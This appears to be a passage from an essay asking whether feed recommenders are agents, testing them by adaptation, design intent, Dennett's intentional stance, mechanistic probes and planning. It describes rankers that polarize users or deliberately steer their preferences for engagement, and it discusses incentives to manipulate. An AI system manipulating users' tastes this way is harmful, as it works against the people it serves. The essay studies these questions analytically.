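The daily retrained predictor passes the adaptation test on a loose reading, because its policy responds to changes that have already happened in its users, including changes it caused. In the earlier example, the gardening video has a 0.32 chance of a click and the political video 0.30, so the predictor shows the gardening video, however strongly the political one raises later clicks. If enough people became more political for other reasons, their clicks would push the political video past 0.32 and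 the predictor would show it instead. But the predictor does not adapt in order to change its users, which is the kind of adaptation in dispute.

### What the builders meant

The design-intent test is easy to apply only to the two plain click predictors, whose builders wanted accurate forecasts of the next reaction. In the other cases, the result depends on whose intention counts. The engineer who wrote the training code for the 28-day series may have wanted good forecasts, while the manager who chose the metric wanted people to come back. Neither necessarily meant to change anyone's tastes, but if the product team planned to get viewers into the habit of a nightly visit, someone did intend such a change. With a theory of group agency, we might identify which of these intentions was the company's, but we would still have to decide how specifically to describe it.

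Attributing any goal raises the problem of how specifically to describe it. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, compare winning a tennis match with winning it by a certain margin, and doubt that researchers can reliably tell a goal from a more specific version of it. A company that launches whatever raises return visits clearly aims at return visits. It is much less clear whether it aims to get them through habit or a new taste for serials, because its metric counts a satisfied visitor and a compulsive one equally. The broad description seems too weak to support Russell's claim, but the narrow one becomes fair once a company has measured how it changes people and uses the result, as Google did with search ads.

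*ProRL* (2026) describes a recommender that passes even under the narrow description. Its designers say they want it to shift users' preferences. The platform chooses a target item that the user has never engaged with, and the system builds a path of intermediate items leading to it. Training rewards a path if the user is likely to accept each item along the way and if the whole path makes the user more likely to accept the target.

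For safety purposes, design intent is a poor test by itself, because it would count a path-building recommender as an agent even if it influenced nobody, and would exclude a ranker that hooked millions of people by accident.

### Whether "it wants engagement" predicts more

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed judging such descriptions by how well they predict. His *Intentional Systems* (1971) considers three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. One can trace the electricity through its circuits (the physical stance), follow its program (the design stance), or assume that it has certain information and wants to win, and work out its best move (the intentional stance). A human opponent has to rely on the intentional stance, because a good chess program is too complicated for the other two. According to *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), any system that people can predict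 from the intentional stance is an intentional system, "whatever its innards".

A feed ranker is also too complicated to predict from its weights. But while a chess player can work out good moves from the rules of chess, nobody can work out from first principles which of 300 videos a stranger will click. The best guide is what that person and similar people have clicked before. For a click predictor, assuming "it wants clicks" therefore leads to nearly the same forecasts as assuming "it shows what was clicked before". The forecasts differ in cases such as a brilliant new video that resembles nothing in the logs. A ranker that wanted clicks would put the video at the top, but a frozen predictor probably won't, as the second description implies.

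Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. An observer compares two families of descriptions. A "device" description is a rule from what the system has observed to what it does next. An "agent" description names a goal and assumes that the system mostly picks the best action for reaching it. If the observer starts out undecided, Bayes' rule gives

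P(agent | behavior) = P(behavior | agent) ÷ [P(behavior | agent) + P(behavior | device)]

Each probability on the right is a weighted average over one family of descriptions, and simpler descriptions can get more weight. Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moved around a small grid with four balloons. When the triangle went straight to one balloon, the agent family explained its path about 940 times better than the device family. When it ran in circles, the device family explained its path more than 200 million times better than the agent family.

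Of their informal examples, a feed ranker is closer to the thermostat than to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The thermostat sits on a "knife edge" because the mechanical description, "heat when the room is too cold", is about as simple as the goal, "keep the room at the right temperature". AlphaGo contains a network that picks strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of that network would be a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is short. A ranker has a huge list of numbers too, but a short rule about past clicks roughly reproduces a click predictor, while no such rule reproduces strong Go.

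A long-horizon policy can be easier to distinguish from that rule. Suppose an observer watches the ranker that Kasirzadeh and Evans trained and sees it show a left-wing user eight right-wing articles in a row. Let each description be right 90 percent of the time, with its errors split evenly between the other two sources. "It shows what this user clicked before" then gives each right-wing article a probability of 0.05. "It wants the most clicks by the end" gives each a probability of 0.9. The eight articles favor the goal by

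(0.9 ÷ 0.05)⁸ = 18⁸ ≈ 11 billion to one

This comparison overstates the goal's advantage, because a better rule exists. "Find out the user's side, show the other side for a while, then switch back" predicts the same eight articles and is hardly longer. Kenton and colleagues raise a related objection, that the compression test is based only on what a system actually does and so may count something as an agent because its behavior happens to suit a goal. The adaptation test can distinguish the goal from the better rule. If opposing articles stopped hardening users' views, the frozen policy would still show them before switching back, while the continuously updated policy would stop doing so after enough new data. The frozen policy thus behaves like an agent only as long as its users react as they did in training.

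Dennett gives another reason to predict from goals when rankers are selected by return visits. Travelers who found life on a distant planet, and had reason to think natural selection had shaped it, could expect the creatures to respond to common events in ways that helped them survive and reproduce, even without knowing how the creatures worked. After many rounds of 28-day tests, one could similarly expect a ranker to handle common situations in ways that bring people back. A rule about past clicks would not predict that the ranker would show a growing share of serials if serials got fewer clicks at first. This reasoning fails where selection is weak and works poorly for rare situations. A skeptic can also point out that "keep whichever version brings more people back" is as short as any description of a goal, which makes the selection loop a borderline case again.

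Any measure of this kind must rule out trivial goals, because every ranker perfectly achieves the goal of showing exactly what it shows. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) lets researchers define goals over variables that exclude the system's own actions, which for a feed could be clicks or later visits. It is still hard to detect a goal when the system's choices make no difference to it. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns, so its behavior can't show whether it wanted to go there. Similarly, if a user never clicks on anything, a ranker's choices can't show whether it is pursuing clicks.

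### What the ranker represents

One mechanistic test is whether the system both represents how users change and compares possible futures. A click predictor might well represent that someone is drifting toward politics, because this helps it predict the next click. Estimating how its own choice will affect the drift would not help it make that prediction.

The 28-day tests compare outcomes that actually happen. No part of the system predicts those outcomes beforehand, so it does not meet this test of agency. Trying out versions can be worse for users than predicting their effects, because a harmful version affects thousands of people before the company can reject it.

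The long-horizon policy's estimates of later engagement are a very compressed comparison of futures. The network may also represent the change in the person, since training can produce representations that nobody asked for. In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues cite a study of systems trained to play capture the flag, whose networks had patterns of activity corresponding to the flag's status. They also cite evidence that a language model trained only on transcripts of a board game learned to model the board.

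Researchers could look for something similar in a ranker by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the network's activity whether an item will change what a user later wants. A successful probe would show that the network contains this information. Because a network can contain information that doesn't affect its output, researchers would also have to alter the activity the probe reads and see whether the ranking changes.

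*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2024) describes a more general probe, which trains classifiers on networks that received either sparse or frequent feedback and treats sparse feedback as a sign of goal-directedness. The probe could mislead by rating a myopic predictor of rare purchases, which gets sparse feedback, as more goal-directed than a long-horizon ranker that gets a reward for every click.

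### Making plans in new situations

Shah raised his objection in response to the idea that work on recommenders might help with AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He thought the core of that problem was that an AI system acts deliberately and makes plans in new situations. Recommenders do not do this, so he expected work on them to help very little with alignment. He thought nobody had good enough evidence to say whether feeds are harmful, and that researchers should collect some.

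He is right about the five systems in the table. The policy that Kasirzadeh and Evans trained worked on partisans it had not encountered in training, but only by applying the polarizing strategy it had already learned. If the platform removed every article from the opposing side, a copy that was no longer being updated could not devise another way to harden someone's views. A continuously updated version might find one by trial and error, and a planner could work one out before trying anything.

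However, his criterion combines planning with broad competence, and a system can have the second without the first. Nearly every game of Go reaches positions that no one has played before, and AlphaGo's network picks good moves in them without planning. A ranker that generalized as well could steer people in unfamiliar circumstances without forming a plan. No evidence suggests that current rankers generalize that well about how people change, but the possibility is a reason to watch for broad competence as well as planning.

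Recent definitions of "agent" mostly support Shah's verdict. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, requires a measurable and lasting effect on the environment, state awareness that persists between interactions, and multi-step planning, "not just optimization". Feed rankers may meet the first two requirements, but none of the five rankers does multi-step planning. Bent also excludes systems with fixed optimization targets. That seems too strict for safety purposes, because it would exclude a highly capable planner whose only aim was to maximize watch time.

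According to *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), agentic systems decide when to act and do not merely respond to requests. This also counts against a feed ranker, which runs only when someone opens the feed. Facebook's notification policy comes closer to meeting this test, since it decides whether to interrupt people. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) requires a closed loop, in which a system observes, keeps track of its state, decides, acts and adjusts to the result. A ranker fails this test if the loop must be completed within a single refresh of the feed, but arguably passes if the loop can span a whole evening, because each refresh takes account of what the user did after the last one.

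Other definitions lean the opposite way. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its "functional agency" on the adaptation test and acknowledges that AI researchers set looser conditions for agency than people apply to humans. There is also a long tradition of counting "reactive" systems as agents, though they follow condition-action rules and have no model of the world. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports that the term still has no widely accepted definition.

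### Recommenders built on language models

Researchers describe some of the recommenders they built in 2025 and 2026 as planning. Lin and colleagues caution that many recommenders based on language models still only react to prompts. In *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026), "hierarchical planning" means that a language model describes the user's next interest in words and an ordinary recommendation model finds matching items. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) adds a second language model that aligns proposals for novel interests with users' feedback. This increased engagement in live experiments. Such a system may well change what people want by introducing them to new things, but it predicts one step ahead, and the verdict on each test of agency stays the same.

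*AgenticRec* (2026) comes closer to planning, because a language model reasons in several steps and calls tools before it produces a ranked list. The system plans how to make the list, but its training objective scores only the list's quality against recorded feedback, not the list's later effect on the user. It could therefore meet Bent's planning requirement and still be myopic in Russell's sense.

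Making a recommender conversational does not by itself give it an incentive to hold people's attention. *Experience-Driven Online Learning for Agentic Recommender Systems* (2026) trains a conversational recommender from its own interactions. The system adapts and acts in a closed loop, but it learns to shorten conversations by recommending the target item earlier, and more often on the first turn.

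By contrast, *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) combines a language model that chooses categories with a long-horizon policy that picks items within them. The policy trains on simulated users who can lose interest and leave. It resembles the long-horizon policy in the table, but training can reward it for changing users' tastes only if the simulation allows those tastes to change. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) warns that simulated feedback may not match real behavior, especially when recommendations influence future preferences.

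*ProRL* changes the results of more tests than any of these. Its path of intermediate items is a plan for changing a person, so it passes the mechanism test as well as the design-intent test. Shah distinguished recommenders that might polarize people as a side effect from tools that people might build to persuade, and was confident that the second kind was possible. *ProRL* is the second kind, although it steers people toward an item rather than a political belief.

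Language models outside the ranker also affect the verdicts when they do the engineers' work. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) describes language-model agents that propose improvements to YouTube's rankers and are in use on several parts of the service. A fast loop screens their proposals offline, and a slow loop runs live A/B tests on the company's main business metrics. The ranker is a reinforcement-learning model that orders the videos on YouTube's watch page. This is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning is in regular use than the earlier three-week trial, but it doesn't establish the model's planning horizon. On average, the agents' improvements beat 64 percent of the previous six months' manual launches on a YouTube-wide metric and 73 percent on a metric for the watch page.

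This weakens Shah's objection. The ranker still only scores videos, but the loop that produces it now contains software that devises and tests changes nobody has tried. If the 28-day series in the table used such software, its entry under "new plans" would become yes. Its entry under "mechanism" would also change if the language models reasoned about how a proposal would alter people's habits, but better business metrics don't show whether they do. *RecHarness* (2026) describes a Google framework whose outer loop evaluates proposals by delayed business metrics, which would reward slow effects on users if any proposal had them. But *RecHarness* also reports that language models left to choose their own direction waste many resource-intensive trials, so their plans may often be poor.

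### Boundaries and periods

Most of the disagreements in the table come from treating different things as the system or watching them for different lengths of time. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that such choices are unavoidable. In their account, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behavior to that goal. They think an observer must make a choice before judging whether a system meets any of these conditions, and they call the set of choices a reference frame.

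Two observers can both describe a frozen policy correctly and still disagree about whether it is adaptive. The policy gives a left-wing user and a right-wing user different articles, so an observer who counts any change in output will call it adaptive. Another will call it fixed because it always gives the same output for the same history. The result also depends on what is counted as part of the system. The frozen policy fails the adaptation test on its own but passes when it is considered together with the process that trained it.

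The period over which the system is judged can matter just as much. Over one day, the rankers selected by return visits look exactly like a frozen click predictor. A year has room for thirteen 28-day tests, and over that time the series of rankers may move toward whatever brings people back. But if a certain kind of video takes two months to build a habit, which is longer than each test lasts, the series would fail the adaptation test for that habit while passing it for habits that form faster.

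Users adapt too. Someone may click on a cooking video to get more of them, while the ranker learns from the same click. Rajcic and Søgaard use the example of two mice that must anticipate each other's moves to show how quickly such situations become too complicated to calculate. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. This is a good reason to distrust a single score for a feed's agency, but experiments can still show that a model fits badly.

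Whether a ranker counts as an agent doesn't determine whether it harms people. Someone trying to give up gambling may still click on gambling videos, and a frozen click predictor, which is a tool or a borderline case under every test, will keep recommending them. This can harm the person without changing their tastes. A system that passes every test could harm people more deliberately, or it could carefully guide them, step by step, to something they are glad to have found.

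### Whether the dispute is only about a word

If a ranker's status as an agent depends on the frame, and the harm it does is the same either way, one might conclude that the dispute is merely verbal, and that calling a ranker an agent adds nothing once everyone agrees on what it does, how it learns and whom it affects. Dennett gives this view some support, since he considered the choice of stance pragmatic. The same person could take the intentional stance when playing against a chess computer, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it. Similarly, a user who wants to put the phone down might do well to treat the feed as an opponent trying to keep them for another half hour, while an engineer tracing a bad recommendation should look at the logs.

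If the dispute were merely verbal, the verdicts would all recommend the same remedy. They don't.

| Verdict | Remedy it recommends | How the remedy can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The ranker is a tool | Adjust its weights or remove harmful items | Retraining or selection restores the effect |
| The training or selection loop is the agent | Change the credit for later clicks or the launch metric | A frozen ranker already in use stays the same |
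| The trained policy is the agent | Test it before release, shorten its horizon or penalize influence | Test users may not react as real people do |
| The system makes plans | Limit what it can change and review its proposals | Reviewers may miss a proposal that works by changing users |
| The builders meant it | Change their incentives through law or oversight | Effects that nobody intended continue |

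Suppose a regulator orders a company to remove the serials from the earlier example because they keep teenagers up at night. If the ranker is a frozen click predictor, removing them is enough. If the company selects rankers by return visits, the regulator would also have to change that metric or require the company to measure sleep or regret alongside it. If language models propose new versions of the ranker, another habit-forming format could appear sooner, because the models can look for formats the order doesn't cover.

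Developers face similar choices in training. Carroll and colleagues distinguish between removing a system's incentive to influence people, for example by heavily penalizing influence, and hiding that incentive by training the system as if its outputs could not affect people. Even if the incentive is hidden in training, it remains when rankers are later selected by how often users return.

A defender of the verbal view can accept all this and restate it without the word "agent", saying that the selection loop responds to effects that appear within 28 days while the frozen predictor responds to none. That restatement is accurate, and for an engineer it is probably more useful than any verdict. But it keeps the distinctions that the tests were drawing, so the dispute was about more than a word. Dennett later took a similar position in a passage that *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes,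 calling belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", though one that can be discerned only by someone using a certain predictive strategy. However people choose to describe a ranker, what happens after the serials are gone determines whether their description predicted correctly.
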